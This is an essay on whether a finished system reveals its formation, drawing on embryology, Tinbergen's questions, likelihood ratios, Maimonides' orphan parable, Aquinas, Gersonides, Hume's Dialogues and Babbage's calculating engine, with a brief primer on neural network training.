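# Can a finished system show how it was formed?

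## The question and the ideas it needs

An adult human heart is a pump with four chambers. The two on the right pump blood from the body to the lungs, and the two on the left pump blood from the lungs to the rest of the body. A wall keeps the two streams apart, valves stop the blood from flowing backwards, and a small patch of cells in the right atrium, the upper right chamber, sets the beat. Suppose a physiologist knows all of this in complete detail, down to the pressure in each chamber at every instant, and someone asks her how a heart forms in an embryo.

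Her correct understanding of how the heart works could mislead her about how it forms. She might reason that a heart without a wall down the middle would mix the two streams, so the four chambers must be there from the outset, only very small. But the heart begins as a single channel with no dividing wall, formed when two thin tubes in the embryo fuse about three weeks after fertilisation. This channel soon beats and pushes blood from its tail end to its head end. From about day 23 it bends into a loop, and over the next two weeks walls grow inwards and divide it into chambers. Even then, the wall between the two upper chambers keeps an opening until birth, through which blood crosses from right to left.

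How much, then, can we learn about how a thing formed from knowing how it works? Astronomers face this question with the solar system, psychologists with the adult mind, biologists with living species, and computer scientists with trained neural networks. In this report, a *finished system* is one that has fully formed and now works in a settled way. *Formation* is the whole process that produced it, and *development* is formation that passes through stages in one individual, such as an embryo or a child. A system's *mechanism* is its parts and the way they act together to produce its behaviour. The physiologist was asked about development, but what she knows is a mechanism.

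### Starting state, stages and causes

A person who asks how something formed may want to know its starting state, the stages it passed through, or the causes that drove the change. The heart starts as a horseshoe-shaped region of cells near the head of the embryo. This region forms a pair of tubes, which merge into a single tube that bends into a loop and is later divided by walls. The causes include chemical signals from neighbouring tissue and the programmed death of cells where the two tubes merge.

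Knowing a system's starting point, the stages it passed through or the causes of its formation does not mean knowing the other two. Embryologists can date the bending of the heart tube but have no agreed explanation of why it turns as it does. Someone looking at a chess position from the middle of a game knows how the pieces started and the rules that governed every move, but often cannot work out the order of the moves. Gravity and friction explain why a marble is at rest at the bottom of a bowl, but its starting point cannot be recovered because it could have rolled down from anywhere on the rim. The claim that a finished system reveals its past is therefore too vague to test until someone specifies whether it concerns the start, the stages or the causes.

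### Tinbergen's four questions

Biologists have a standard way to separate questions about how something works from questions about how it came about. The Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen set it out in 1963 for the study of animal behaviour. Julian Huxley had earlier listed causation, survival value and evolution as the major problems of biology, and Tinbergen added ontogeny, the development of the individual. Taborsky (2014) credits the four questions with guiding students of behaviour for five decades, but attributes part of that influence to a misunderstanding of the purpose of Tinbergen's article. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, matches Tinbergen's words to the names now in use and sorts the questions into two proximate ones, about mechanism and individual development, and two evolutionary ones. Each question has a different answer when asked about the song of a male white-crowned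 sparrow, a North American bird.

| Tinbergen's word | Usual name now | Kind | Why does the sparrow sing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causation | Mechanism | Proximate | Lengthening days raise his testosterone, and nerve cells in his brain drive the muscles of his vocal organ. |
| Ontogeny | Ontogeny | Proximate | As a fledgling he heard adult males and memorised their song, and months later he practised until his own matched it. |
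| Evolution | Phylogeny | Evolutionary | He descends from birds that already learned their songs. |
| Survival value | Adaptive significance | Evolutionary | Singing keeps rivals off his territory and attracts a mate. |

A complete wiring diagram of the sparrow's song circuit would explain the mechanism, but not whether he copied his song or would have sung it anyway. Some birds, such as the eastern phoebe, sing normally without ever having heard another of their kind. The song's present use in holding a territory also doesn't show what the sparrow's distant ancestors sounded like.

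Confusing a question about evolution with one about development can distort our picture of the past. Currie's *Scientific Knowledge & the Deep Past* gives an example from pachycephalosaurs, dinosaurs with thickened skulls. Some of the fossil skulls are flat on top and others are domed. The difference might separate species, which would make it a matter of evolution, or it might separate the young from the old of a single species, which would make it a matter of development. Currie reports that Schott and colleagues assembled forty skulls from one rock formation in Alberta. The flat-topped skulls were smaller, and the two kinds came from overlapping layers of rock, which fits development better than evolution. If palaeontologists had counted juveniles as separate species, they would have overestimated how many kinds of dinosaur lived in the late Cretaceous, and that estimate affects explanations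 of why the dinosaurs died out.

*Through Time and Across Traits*, a 2026 paper on human evolution, presents the four questions as logically distinct and credits Tinbergen with the point that many disputes disappear once the parties see that they are answering different questions. That is right, but an answer to one question can still be evidence for an answer to another. For example, white-crowned sparrows sing in local dialects. An ornithologist who hears a male singing the dialect of a particular valley has good reason to think that he learned his song there, although she has observed only how he sings now.

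### Mechanism and trace

Evidence of this sort can come from the mechanism itself, or from marks that have no function in it. The adult heart has such a mark, the fossa ovalis, a shallow oval dent in the wall between the upper chambers where blood crossed before birth. The dent contributes nothing to the pumping, so the physiologist could explain every heartbeat without mentioning it. It is a *vestige*, a part that remains after losing its role.

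It is also a *trace*, a present feature that would probably be absent or different had the past been different. Working parts can be traces too. The coronary sinus, a vein that returns blood from the heart's own muscle, is a remnant of the sinus venosus, the region through which blood first enters the embryonic tube. But a working part's usefulness could also explain its form, whereas the dent can't be explained by what it does for the circulation. A heart valve would need much the same shape whatever route the embryo had taken to it, so the shape is weak evidence about the route.

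But someone who knows nothing about fetal hearts can't tell from the dent how the heart formed. Currie describes a trace as a downstream remnant of a past event, and holds that any inference from it needs a theory of how that event could have led to the present state. Archaeologists and philosophers call this midrange theory, a term from the archaeologist Lewis Binford. To infer an animal from a skull-shaped rock, a person has to understand how minerals can replace bone. For the heart, the theory came from anatomists who examined embryos and newborns, and the physiologist could not have got it from her pressure measurements. Traces also decay. Many remains never fossilise, and even a careful excavation destroys some of the information in the ground.

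### Retrodiction and the likelihood ratio

*Retrodiction* is inference from a present state to a past one. A doctor retrodicts when working out what caused a patient's symptoms, and predicts when giving a prognosis. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. If the marble starts from one of eight points on the rim of the bowl, chosen at random, anyone can predict where it will come to rest, but someone who arrives afterwards cannot work out where it began.

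*Limits on Inferring the Past* (2018), a paper in physics, gives the exact relation between the two, with entropy as the measure of uncertainty. In words, it is this:

> uncertainty about the start, once the end is known = uncertainty about the end, once the start is known − (overall uncertainty about the end − overall uncertainty about the start)

The marble example provides a simple check. Eight equally likely starting points amount to 3 bits of uncertainty, because three yes-or-no questions can pick out one of eight. The end point is certain whether or not the starting point is known. The right-hand side is therefore 0 − (0 − 3) = 3 bits, which means that finding the marble at the bottom removes none of the original uncertainty. In other cases, such as when particles start close together and then spread, an observer can know more about where they were than about where they will be.

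Most real cases fall somewhere between the marble and a perfect record. The present state makes some pasts more credible than others without proving any of them. Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, measure this kind of evidence with the *likelihood ratio*, the number of times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Their example is a system that is always in one of two states, which a farm gate can illustrate. If the gate was open last night, the probability that it is open this morning is 0.96. If it was shut last night, that probability is 0.02. When a walker finds the gate open this morning, the likelihood ratio is 0.96 divided by 0.02, or 48, in favour of its having been open last night. Sober and Steel use the statistician Richard Royall's convention that a ratio of 8 separates strong evidence from weak, and by that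 standard the walker's evidence is very strong.

Even with this evidence, the gate was probably shut last night if the farmer shuts it on 999 nights out of 1,000. The odds against its being open were 999 to 1 before the walker looked, and evidence with a ratio of 48 only lowers them to about 21 to 1. The ratio measures how far the evidence should shift a belief, so the final belief also depends on the initial one.

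A ratio of exactly 1 means that the evidence supports neither hypothesis over the other. In a 1921 thought experiment that Currie discusses, Bertrand Russell supposed that the world sprang into existence five minutes ago, complete with its fossils and its people's memories of earlier years. Every present observation is just as probable on that hypothesis as on the ordinary one, so the ratio is always 1 and no observation can count against it. In serious disputes about the past, the competing hypotheses rarely make every observation equally probable.

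The figures of 0.96 and 0.02 describe what happens to the gate between last night and this morning, which depends on how often people pass through it and whether they close it behind them. A walker who understood hinges and latches perfectly but didn't know how people on the farm use the gate could not calculate the ratio.

### Neural networks and their training

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a likely next word, through many simple arithmetical steps. The *weights* are the adjustable numbers in those steps, and a large network has billions of them. They usually start as random numbers, and *training* changes them. The training program repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would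 have reduced the error. A *random seed* is a number that fixes the random choices in training, typically including the starting weights and the order of the examples, so changing only the seed produces a different network from the same data. The starting weights, the data, their order and the settings together make up the *training history*. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the network saved partway through training. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes internally as it turns a particular input into an output. A finished network's weights stay the same for every input, but its activations change. The pattern of activations with which the network encodes an input is its *representation* of that input.

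These systems are useful for studying formation because their earlier stages can be saved. A researcher who kept the checkpoints can compare a guess about the earlier stages with the stages themselves, and can run the whole formation again from another seed.

### Three positions

Sceptics hold that knowing how a finished system works does not support secure conclusions about how it formed. The medieval philosopher Moses Maimonides argued that a finished thing does not show how it began, and David Hume argued that unknown principles may operate in an unfamiliar situation. Their opponents hold that the present is good evidence of the past because it contains "so many traces of past events", as the philosopher Carol Cleland writes in *Differences in the methodology and justification of the field sciences*. On the conditional view, which includes Sober and Steel's analysis, the answer depends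 on how much of the difference between a system's possible pasts is preserved as it forms.

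## Maimonides: a finished thing does not show how it began

Moses Maimonides (1138–1204) was a physician, an authority on Jewish law and the leading Jewish philosopher of the Middle Ages. In 1190 he completed a long book for readers who felt torn between philosophy and their religion. Part of the book discusses whether the world had a beginning. Aristotle and his followers had argued that the world has always existed. Maimonides believed that God created it, and he thought many of their arguments rested on a mistake about what a finished thing can show.

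In chapter 17 of the second part of the *Guide for the Perplexed* (English translation, 1904), Maimonides explains the mistake, starting with the human egg. The egg has one nature before conception, another when it meets the semen and begins to develop, and a third once it has become a living child after birth. He thinks the same holds for anything that comes to be, even when existing material only takes a new form. A loaf of bread is firm and dry, and nobody could tell by touching it that the dough was wet and sticky.

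Maimonides concludes that the nature of a finished thing does not show what it was like when it began to form, and that its condition then does not show what it was like before that. He warns that anyone who argues from the finished thing to its beginning will "reject evident truths and admit false opinions".

### The orphan on the island

To show how a sensible person could make this mistake, Maimonides imagines a healthy boy whose mother dies a few months after his birth. His father raises him alone on an island, where the boy never sees a woman or a female animal. He grows up wise and well informed, and one day he asks someone how human beings come into existence.

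The answer is correct. A human being begins inside the body of another human being, a female, and is very small there, but alive. He moves, takes in nourishment and grows, and at a certain stage he comes out and goes on growing. The orphan asks whether this small person ate, drank and breathed through his mouth and nostrils, and whether he excreted anything. On hearing that he did not, the orphan sets out to prove that the whole account is impossible:

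- Anyone who stops breathing dies within a short time, so nobody could live for months shut up in a bag inside a body.
- A live bird would die as soon as a person swallowed it, so one living creature cannot survive in another's belly.
- Anyone who takes no food or drink by mouth dies within days, so nobody could go without for months.
- Anyone who takes in food and cannot excrete it soon suffers great pain and dies.
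- A hole in the belly is fatal, yet he is supposed to believe that the navel of the foetus is open.
- If the limbs of the foetus are whole, it ought to open its eyes and stretch out its hands and legs.

The first five proofs start from premises that are true, or nearly true, of the people and animals the orphan knows. Adults suffocate and starve, and in the twelfth century a hole in the belly was usually fatal. The swallowed bird is also a finished animal that already depends on its lungs. In the last proof, he assumes that a part that exists must already work as it does in an adult, much as the physiologist assumed that the heart must have four chambers from the start.

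Set out in full, the proof from breathing has this form:

1. A human being who goes without breath for more than a few minutes dies.
2. A foetus is a human being who goes without breath for months.
3. Therefore a foetus cannot stay alive.

Everything the orphan has observed supports the first line, but only for people who have already been born. To reach the third line, he needs the first to hold for human beings at every stage, and he has not observed the stages before birth. The first line is false at those stages, since a foetus gets its oxygen from its mother's blood. More knowledge of adults wouldn't have helped him. However precisely he measured how long his father could hold his breath, he would have got the same result whether people begin in wombs or in some other way. In Sober and Steel's terms, the measurement has a likelihood ratio of 1 between those two hypotheses.

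### The proofs that the world had no beginning

Maimonides says that this is exactly the dispute between Aristotle and the followers of Moses. The Aristotelians observed a finished world, found the rules by which things in it come to be and pass away, and concluded that the world itself could not have come to be. Maimonides accepts the rules but denies that they apply to the world's beginning.

One of the proofs concerns prime matter, which in Aristotle's physics is the ultimate material of things. When a sculptor makes a statue, bronze takes on a new shape, and when an animal dies, its material turns into something else. Prime matter underlies all such changes. It has no form of its own but never exists without one. López-Farjeat's *Aquinas on the Eternity of the World* gives the version of the proof that Thomas Aquinas later answered. The argument is that whatever comes to be comes from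 some underlying material. Prime matter has no underlying material, so it never came to be and must always have existed. Since it never exists without form, a world of formed things must always have existed too.

Maimonides agrees that prime matter did not come to be as a man comes to be from an egg. But he holds that God created it from nothing, with the character it still has, including being the material from which everything else arises. The rule that things come from an underlying material describes what happens once matter exists, so it doesn't show whether matter itself had a beginning.

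The proof from motion works in a similar way. A ball rolls because a hand pushed it, and the hand moved because of something earlier. A first motion would need some change to set it off, and that change would itself be an earlier motion. Maimonides grants that we cannot imagine motion as a whole starting and stopping as single motions do. He even grants that someone who watches the heavens turn cannot conceive that they were ever not turning. But these are facts about a world already in motion, and he does not think they constrain whatever set it going.

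Another argument against creation from nothing starts from the rule that whatever comes to be must first have existed potentially in something else, as an oak does in an acorn. By this rule, if the world came to be, something with the potential to become a world must have existed before it, so the world was not created from nothing. Maimonides replies that the rule holds in the present world, where each thing originates in another, but that nothing we perceive or understand can prove that it also holds for a thing created from nothing.

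Maimonides argues the same way about the heavens. The Aristotelians thought that plants and animals perish because they contain opposing elements, and that the heavens, which contain no opposites, could not have come into being and cannot perish. He accepts that the heavens contain no opposites, but answers that nobody claims they came into being the way a horse or donkey does.

The *Maimonides* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the common thread as the difference between origin, how a thing first comes to be, and change, how one existing thing turns into another. All four Aristotelian rules are about change. The reply does not address a separate group of arguments that start from the nature of God. One of these is that a perfect being would never begin to do something new, and Maimonides answers it in the next chapter on different grounds.

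### What he claims to have proved

Maimonides imagines the Aristotelians objecting that if the present world proves nothing about its creation, how can he know that it was created at all, or that forces other than today's were at work in its creation? He replies that he doesn't need to know this: "we do not desire to prove the Creation, but only its possibility". He would need other arguments to show that creation is the better theory.

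His principle requires this restraint, because it implies that the present world can't show whether it had a beginning. The theologians of the kalam, a school of Islamic thought, had tried to prove from the world as it is that it must have been created, and then to infer a creator. Maimonides does not argue this way, and he accepts that the Aristotelian objections have force against those who do.

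Visi (2002), in *The Guide of the Perplexed as an Encoded Text*, states formally that the principles true of a thing after it has come to be are not necessarily true of it while it is coming to be. This "not necessarily" is enough to keep the Aristotelian arguments for the eternity of the world from being proofs. A proof would need premises that are certain to hold at the time in question, and the orphan's story shows that a premise can be true now without having been true then.

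"Possible" can safely mean here only that nobody has shown creation to be impossible. Maimonides criticised the kalam theologians for treating whatever they could imagine as possible. Visi reports that a modern scholar, Leonard Kravitz, found the same fault in this chapter and concluded that Maimonides could not have meant the argument seriously and that he secretly believed in an eternal world. Visi rejects this reading. Kravitz's objection has some force if Maimonides is claiming to know that a world can arise from nothing, because all his knowledge of what can happen comes from the finished world. It has much less force if he is making only the weaker claim that creation has not been shown to be impossible. The weaker claim fits his wording better, since he says that arguments from the present world do not refute the possibility.

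An Aristotelian could still give up the claim to proof and argue that the world, if it came to be at all, probably came from something else, because everything we have seen come to be did. The orphan's story is a weaker answer to this argument than to a claim of proof. We know that the orphan is wrong because people have observed pregnancies and births, but nobody has observed the beginning of a world. The story therefore shows only that the Aristotelians may be making the orphan's mistake.

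### Does a finished thing hold no clue at all?

Elsewhere in the chapter, Maimonides goes much further and writes that the properties of fully developed things "contain no clue" to the properties those things had before they were complete. This claim is stronger than he needs. He needs only to show that a present property can mislead us about the past, and so isn't proof, but saying that it holds no clue denies that it is evidence at all.

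The orphan's own navel is a counterexample. It does nothing for him now, and he would have little reason to expect such a mark on a person who had come into existence fully formed, whereas a person once fed through a cord attached there would very probably have a scar. The navel is a trace of how he was formed, and its likelihood ratio strongly favours the account he is trying to refute. He mentions the open navel of the foetus, but only as an absurdity, and never connects it with the closed one on his own belly.

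In fairness to Maimonides, the orphan could not have inferred from his navel alone that he had grown in a womb, because he lacked the background theory that Currie says every trace requires. But once someone had told him about the womb, his navel should have counted as evidence for it.

The orphan's beliefs about adults could also have helped him if he had stated them more generally. A foetus needs air and food, as an adult does, but gets them by a different route. If he had reasoned that every living human being must get nourishment somehow, and that a foetus does not get it by mouth, he could have concluded that it enters another way, and the open navel would have been an obvious candidate. He went wrong because he assumed the adult route was the only possible one.

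Two chapters later, Maimonides departs from the strong claim himself, arguing from the present heavens that the world probably had a beginning. His opponents held that whatever is eternal is also necessary, so any feature of the heavens that could just as well have been otherwise would count against eternity and in favour of a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes several such features that he found. Medieval astronomers pictured the heavens as nested spheres, with the outer ones passing their motion to the inner ones, so the spheres nearer the earth ought to turn more slowly. But some fast spheres lie outside slower ones, and others lie inside them. Some stars also shine more brightly than others, and some regions of the sky are crowded while others are nearly empty.

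Maimonides admitted that this argument was not a proof, since astronomers might one day explain what they could not yet explain. They later explained the speeds of the planets by gravity and their distances from the sun, so that part of his argument now has little force. But he was still arguing from the finished world to its origin, and he thought the argument made creation the more credible view. He must therefore have thought that the present holds some clue to the beginning.

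The Arabic gives some support to a milder reading. In the 1904 translation, the properties of the present universe "prove nothing" about its creation. Visi notes that the Arabic verb there shares its stem with *dalīl*, a technical term for a demonstration. If Maimonides meant demonstration throughout, "no clue" overstates his claim, and the chapter is consistent with his later argument about the heavens. In any case, the orphan's story supports only the milder claim. One false inference shows that arguments of a certain form can fail, but some features of a finished thing could still be evidence of how it began. David Hume later reached a similar conclusion on a different ground.

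### Aquinas turns the story on both sides

About sixty years after the *Guide*, the Christian theologian Thomas Aquinas retold the story of the orphan in his commentary on the *Sentences* of Peter Lombard, the standard theology textbook of the time. According to López-Farjeat, Aquinas lists fourteen arguments that the world is eternal, drawn from the substance of the heavens, time, motion and the agent that causes motion. He then lists nine arguments against it and decides that neither list contains a demonstration.

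Aquinas gives the orphan's mistake as the reason. A thing has one nature when it is complete and another when it is first coming to be from its cause, so anyone who argues from a grown man to a child in the womb deceives himself. In Aquinas's shorter version, the boy objects that nobody can live for even a day without breathing, eating and getting rid of waste, let alone nine months. Aquinas says that people make the same error when they argue from the completed world that its beginning was necessary, or that it was impossible. Things that begin to exist now do so through motion, so something must already be moving. He sees no reason why this should hold for a world that comes directly from God.

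Maimonides had already said that his principle does not support proofs of creation, but his main concern was to defend belief in creation against attack. Aquinas applied the principle just as strictly to arguments on his own side. He believed that the world had a beginning, but held that Christians know this only from revelation. He thought the supposed proofs were so weak that a believer who used them against the philosophers would expose the faith to ridicule.

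Aquinas also claimed that Aristotle never meant to offer proofs, and cited a passage where Aristotle lists the eternity of the world among questions on which we lack arguments. López-Farjeat doubts this claim and finds strong reasons to think that both Aristotle and his commentator Averroes considered their arguments demonstrative. What Aristotle intended matters for the history, but the soundness of the orphan objection doesn't depend on it.

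### Gersonides asks for a limit

Gersonides (Levi ben Gershon, 1288–1344) was a Jewish philosopher and astronomer in Provence. He began writing about creation in 1317 because he was dissatisfied with Maimonides' treatment of it, and the essay grew into *The Wars of the Lord*, which he completed in 1329. In the sixth book he objects that Maimonides' principle rules out too much if it holds without exception.

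Visi, who translates the passage, explains that even if the world began, inferring that something caused it requires the rule that nothing comes from nothing. But people learned that rule in the finished world, and on Maimonides' principle it may not have held at the beginning. So no one can prove that the world did not arise without a cause. Gersonides complains that the belief in a beginning is then useless, because it cannot support the further beliefs it was meant to support. Visi thinks he means the beliefs in God's existence, unity and incorporeality.

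Gersonides accepts Maimonides's principle only within limits. Some rules, he says, are due to the present state of the world and may not have held while it was forming. Others belong to the nature of existence itself, and anything that exists must always obey them. He counts the rule that nothing comes from nothing among the latter. This allows him to argue from a created world to a creator, but it also excludes creation from nothing. He concludes that God must have made the world out of matter that already existed, and he reads the opening of Genesis accordingly.

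With this limit in place, Gersonides could treat the origin of the world as a subject for investigation. The *Gersonides* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he spent many chapters arguing that reason can demonstrate creation out of an eternal, formless matter, and that he based what can be known about creation on astronomy. He thought that a remnant of the formless matter from which God shaped everything else survives between the heavenly spheres, as a body that cannot keep a shape. If such a body existed, it would be a trace of the world's formation in the sense used here. No such spheres exist, so the example fails, but the orphan could have reasoned the same way from his navel.

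Gersonides is surely right that the principle needs some limit. Maimonides would hardly have accepted that the world might have begun with a four-sided triangle. But it is hard to say where the limit lies, and Visi finds no test in Gersonides for telling permanent rules from temporary ones. The historian Herbert Davidson suggested that Gersonides relied on intuition.

The orphan had intuitions too. If asked which of his beliefs about people were always true, he would surely have said that people must breathe to live. He would have been wrong about breathing and right about the need for nourishment, but nothing he knew about adults could have shown him the difference. He could have learned it by examining a pregnant animal or by trusting someone who had. Neither Maimonides nor his critics had anything comparable to examine for the origin of the world.

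## Hume: an unfamiliar situation may bring unknown principles into play

The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) drafted his *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion* in the 1750s, and his nephew published it in 1779. In it, three friends discuss what people can learn about God from nature. In the opening letter, Hume contrasts the "accurate philosophical turn" of Cleanthes with the "careless scepticism" of Philo and the rigid orthodoxy of Demea. Scholars still dispute which of them, if any, speaks for Hume.

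In Part II, Cleanthes argues that the world had a designer. He sees it as a great machine made up of countless smaller ones, whose parts fit together at least as well as the parts of anything people build. He reasons that similar effects have similar causes, so the cause of the world must be something like a human mind, though far greater. Philo restates the argument and adds the experience behind it, which is that pieces of steel thrown together never form a watch, while ideas in a mind do arrange themselves into the plan of one. Cleanthes is therefore inferring how a system formed from its finished state, and Philo attacks that inference.

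Editors number the paragraphs within each part, so 2.7 is the seventh paragraph of Part II. Hume has Philo deliver his objections in a rush, but they can be separated into six arguments. Philo asks only for caution in some and rules the inference out in others.

| Paragraph | Philo's argument | Caution or ban? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | The more two cases differ, the weaker the analogy between them. | Caution |
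| 2.17 | A change of size, situation or age can change the result. | Caution |
| 2.18 | The workings of a part are no rule for the origin of the whole. | Ban |
| 2.21 | A finished animal is a poor guide to a foetus, and a finished world to a world in its "embryo-state". | Caution for animals, ban for worlds |
| 2.21 | Nature shows new principles whenever its situation changes. | Ban on confident claims about the origin |
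| 2.24 | A single object without parallel supports no inference from experience. | Ban |

### The arguments for caution

Philo's first argument is about the circulation of blood. People who know that blood circulates in humans do not doubt that it circulates in someone they have just met. If they had seen it circulate only in frogs and fishes, they would strongly presume that it does so in humans, but they would not be certain. The inference that sap circulates in plants because blood circulates in animals is much weaker, and Philo notes that the people who made it turned out to be wrong. Water rises from a plant's roots and mostly evaporates from its leaves.

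On this view, a weak analogy is still some evidence. Hume makes the same point in his own voice in *Of the Reason of Animals*, a chapter of an earlier book, where he writes that when the similarity is less exact, the inference is less conclusive but "still it has some force". Cleanthes could accept this and still hold that the world's resemblance to a machine is some evidence of a designer.

At 2.17, Philo adds that any change of circumstances can have unexpected consequences, and that only new experiments can show whether a particular change matters. This complicates the first argument. Water at 1°C is far more like water at −1°C than like water at 20°C, yet it is liquid at 1°C and 20°C and normally frozen at −1°C. Overall similarity is therefore an unreliable measure of how safe an inference is, so a person also needs to know which differences matter.

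Neither argument depends on the others. Both apply to every inference from experience, whether or not it concerns an origin. Neither prevents Cleanthes from drawing a tentative conclusion.

### The arguments for a ban

Philo then asks whether anyone could learn how a man comes into being by watching a hair grow, or how a tree grows by studying how one of its leaves blows about. The leaf is a good example, since the wind moves a dead leaf in much the same way as a living one. The hair is a poor example because it grows by cell division at its root, and embryos also grow by cell division, so a biologist who studied the root would learn something true about how a man forms. The inference depends on whether the process at work in the part was also at work in forming the whole, and the part's small size doesn't settle that. The ban at 2.18 therefore fails, although the caution at 2.7 still applies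 wherever the part and the whole are very different.

Philo has just denied that thought like ours is active throughout the universe, but at 2.21 he grants it for the sake of argument. Even then, he sees no reason to apply the workings of an established world to one that is still forming. He says we know something about how a finished animal lives and feeds, but must be very careful in applying that knowledge to a foetus, which is where Maimonides' orphan went wrong. He wants still more care with the "animalcule" in the father's body, the sperm cell, which some naturalists of the time took for the beginning of the animal.

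Because of Philo's concession, this argument doesn't depend on the one about parts and wholes. But the comparison with animals supports only as much caution about worlds as he recommends about animals. To rule out the inference for worlds, he also needs a reason to think that a forming world differs more from a finished one than a foetus does from an adult.

His reason, given in the same paragraph, is that even our limited experience shows that nature has countless "springs and principles", and that new ones appear with every change in its situation. The formation of a universe is such a new situation that only a very rash person would claim to know which principles were at work in it.

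Philo's argument is itself an inference from experience. He has seen familiar changes bring new principles into play, and he expects the same of a change that nobody has seen. That is coherent, because people can learn from experience how often their extrapolations fail. A gardener who has lost seedlings in every new soil has good reason to worry about the next one. But Philo's experience is more mixed than he admits, because many rules survive a change of situation. A stone falls in a cellar just as it does on a hilltop. His argument gives us reason to doubt whether present rules held at the beginning, but it doesn't show that they failed.

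The argument at 2.24 has a different basis. If we have always seen two kinds of thing together, we can infer one when we see the other. But we know of only one universe, and nobody saw it begin. Philo says Cleanthes would need experience of the origin of worlds, and that having seen people build ships and cities is not enough. If he is right, no amount of order in the world could support any account of how it began.

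This ban requires the premise that the universe has no parallel, but not unknown principles or a comparison with embryos. Cleanthes denies that premise when he calls the universe a machine, so Philo must show, with the help of 2.7, that the resemblance is too slight to put the universe in the same class as machines.

### An engine that changes its rule

Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical calculators, described in 1837 how one of them could follow one rule for a very long time and then switch to another. He asks the reader to imagine watching a wheel display 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to 100,000,001. The next number is 100,010,002, which is 10,000 more than the reader expects. The four after that are too large by 30,000, 60,000, 100,000 and 150,000. These excesses are 10,000 times the triangular numbers 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, which come from adding 1, then 2, then 3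 and so on.

The new rule lasts for 2,761 terms. Another then holds for about 1,430 terms, and another for about 950. Nobody touches the engine while it runs, and every change follows from how its maker set it at the start. If the engine made ten turns a minute, as Babbage supposed it might, someone watching continuously would see the first rule hold for nineteen years.

In all that time, the observer would see nothing that favoured one of these hypotheses over the other:

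- The engine always adds one.
- The engine adds one until it reaches 100,000,001 and then changes its rule as described.

Both hypotheses predict each of the first 100,000,001 numbers with certainty, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The observer will surely prefer the first hypothesis because it is simpler, but the numbers on the wheel don't favor either one.

The engine can also mislead someone about the past, which is Philo's concern. Suppose a visitor arrives just after the change and sees 100,010,002, then 100,030,003, then 100,060,004. The gaps are 20,001 and 30,001, and as she keeps watching, each gap is 10,000 larger than the one before. To work out the earlier numbers, she makes the gap 10,000 smaller at each step back. Her first two answers, 100,000,001 and 100,000,000, are correct. Her third is 100,009,999, but the wheel had shown 99,999,999. If she continues back to the first number,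 she will get about 50 billion billion instead of 1.

Babbage used the example to argue for design. He thought a maker who could arrange every change in advance showed more skill than one who had to intervene each time. He compared the engine's successive rules with those that govern a caterpillar and then a butterfly. But his example also supports Philo's warning, because the visitor knows the present rule exactly and is still wrong about what came before.

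He also imagined a second engine that shows the same numbers, but only because its maker readjusts it before each change. Nobody could tell the two apart by watching their wheels. Opening them might help, since the first engine must contain the arrangements for all its rules, while the second needs only those for its current rule. Someone who examined the first closely enough could discover the rule it used to follow, but the second might contain no sign of its earlier rule.

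The first engine was also following a single, wider rule all along, and the observer had seen only part of it. Similarly, ice and liquid water obey the same physics. A principle that seems new in an unfamiliar situation may be an old one whose effects had not appeared before, and in that case people can hope to discover it.

### Copernicus and the other earths

At 2.25, Philo sees that Cleanthes is growing impatient and stops. Cleanthes says that a quibbler could raise all the same objections against Copernicus, who held that the earth moves around the sun. Such a person might ask whether anyone has seen other earths move. If Philo's objections would also rule out the earth's motion, which both men accept, something must be wrong with them.

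Philo interrupts to say that we do have other earths. We see the moon and Venus turn on their axes, the planets go around the sun, and smaller moons go around Jupiter and Saturn. He adds that Galileo first had to show that the earth and the heavens were alike. Aristotle's followers had held that the heavens were made of a different, unchanging substance. One of the proofs that Maimonides rejected rested on this doctrine. Galileo began with the moon and argued that, like the earth, it was round, dense, uneven and dark where the sun did not light it. Once people accepted the likeness, they could apply what they had learned about one body to another. Philo challenges Cleanthes to show a similar likeness between building a house and forming a universe, and asks whether he has ever seen worlds form. Nobody in the eighteenth century had, though astronomers have since observed planetary systems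 at various stages of formation around other stars.

This is a good answer to Cleanthes, but it undermines two of Philo's claims. At 2.20, he refused to let one part of nature serve as a rule for another that was very remote from it. He now approves of an inference from Jupiter's moons, hundreds of millions of kilometres away, to the earth. He can hold both views only if "remote" means unlike rather than distant. But then he must allow an inference from one part to another once someone has shown that they are alike, which leaves him with the caution at 2.7.

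Philo also overstates his case when he calls such analogies the "sole proofs" of the Copernican system. In the 1720s, before Hume wrote the *Dialogues*, the English astronomer James Bradley discovered that the stars shift slightly in a yearly cycle. Starlight appears to come from slightly further ahead in the direction the earth is moving, much as vertical rain appears to slant towards a person running through it. As the earth's direction changes over the year, so does the shift. Without observing another earth, Bradley had found an effect that the earth's motion explained and that would be very surprising if the earth stood still. Cleanthes could have answered Philo in the same way if he had pointed to a feature of the world that would be very surprising without a designer.

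### Worlds that grow from seeds

In Part VII, Hume has Philo propose two rival origins for the world. Philo says the world looks more like an animal or a plant than a watch or a knitting-loom, so by Cleanthes' own rule its cause is more likely to resemble generation, the way animals reproduce, or vegetation, the way plants grow from seed. A comet might be the seed of a world, which ripens as it passes from star to star and sprouts when it lands in unformed matter. Or it might be an egg, like one an ostrich leaves in the sand. Philo adds that on a planet of spiders, it would seem natural that the universe was spun from a spider's belly.

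If Philo believed any of this, he would be breaking his own rule by inferring the origin of the whole from how some small parts of it come to be, based on a resemblance alone. Demea protests that he has no data for such extraordinary conclusions. Philo agrees, having argued throughout that nobody has data for any account of how the world began. He is applying Cleanthes' rule to show that it leads to conclusions Cleanthes doesn't want to accept. In Part VIII, Philo says the odds are "a thousand, a million to one" against any of these systems being true, including his own.

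Besides what he borrows from Cleanthes, Philo gives generation an advantage over reason because we see reasoning creatures born every day and never see reason produce generation. If experience gave us no evidence at all about the origin of the universe, this fact would have no weight. Unlike the ban at 2.24, the caution at 2.7 allows one origin to be more probable than another.

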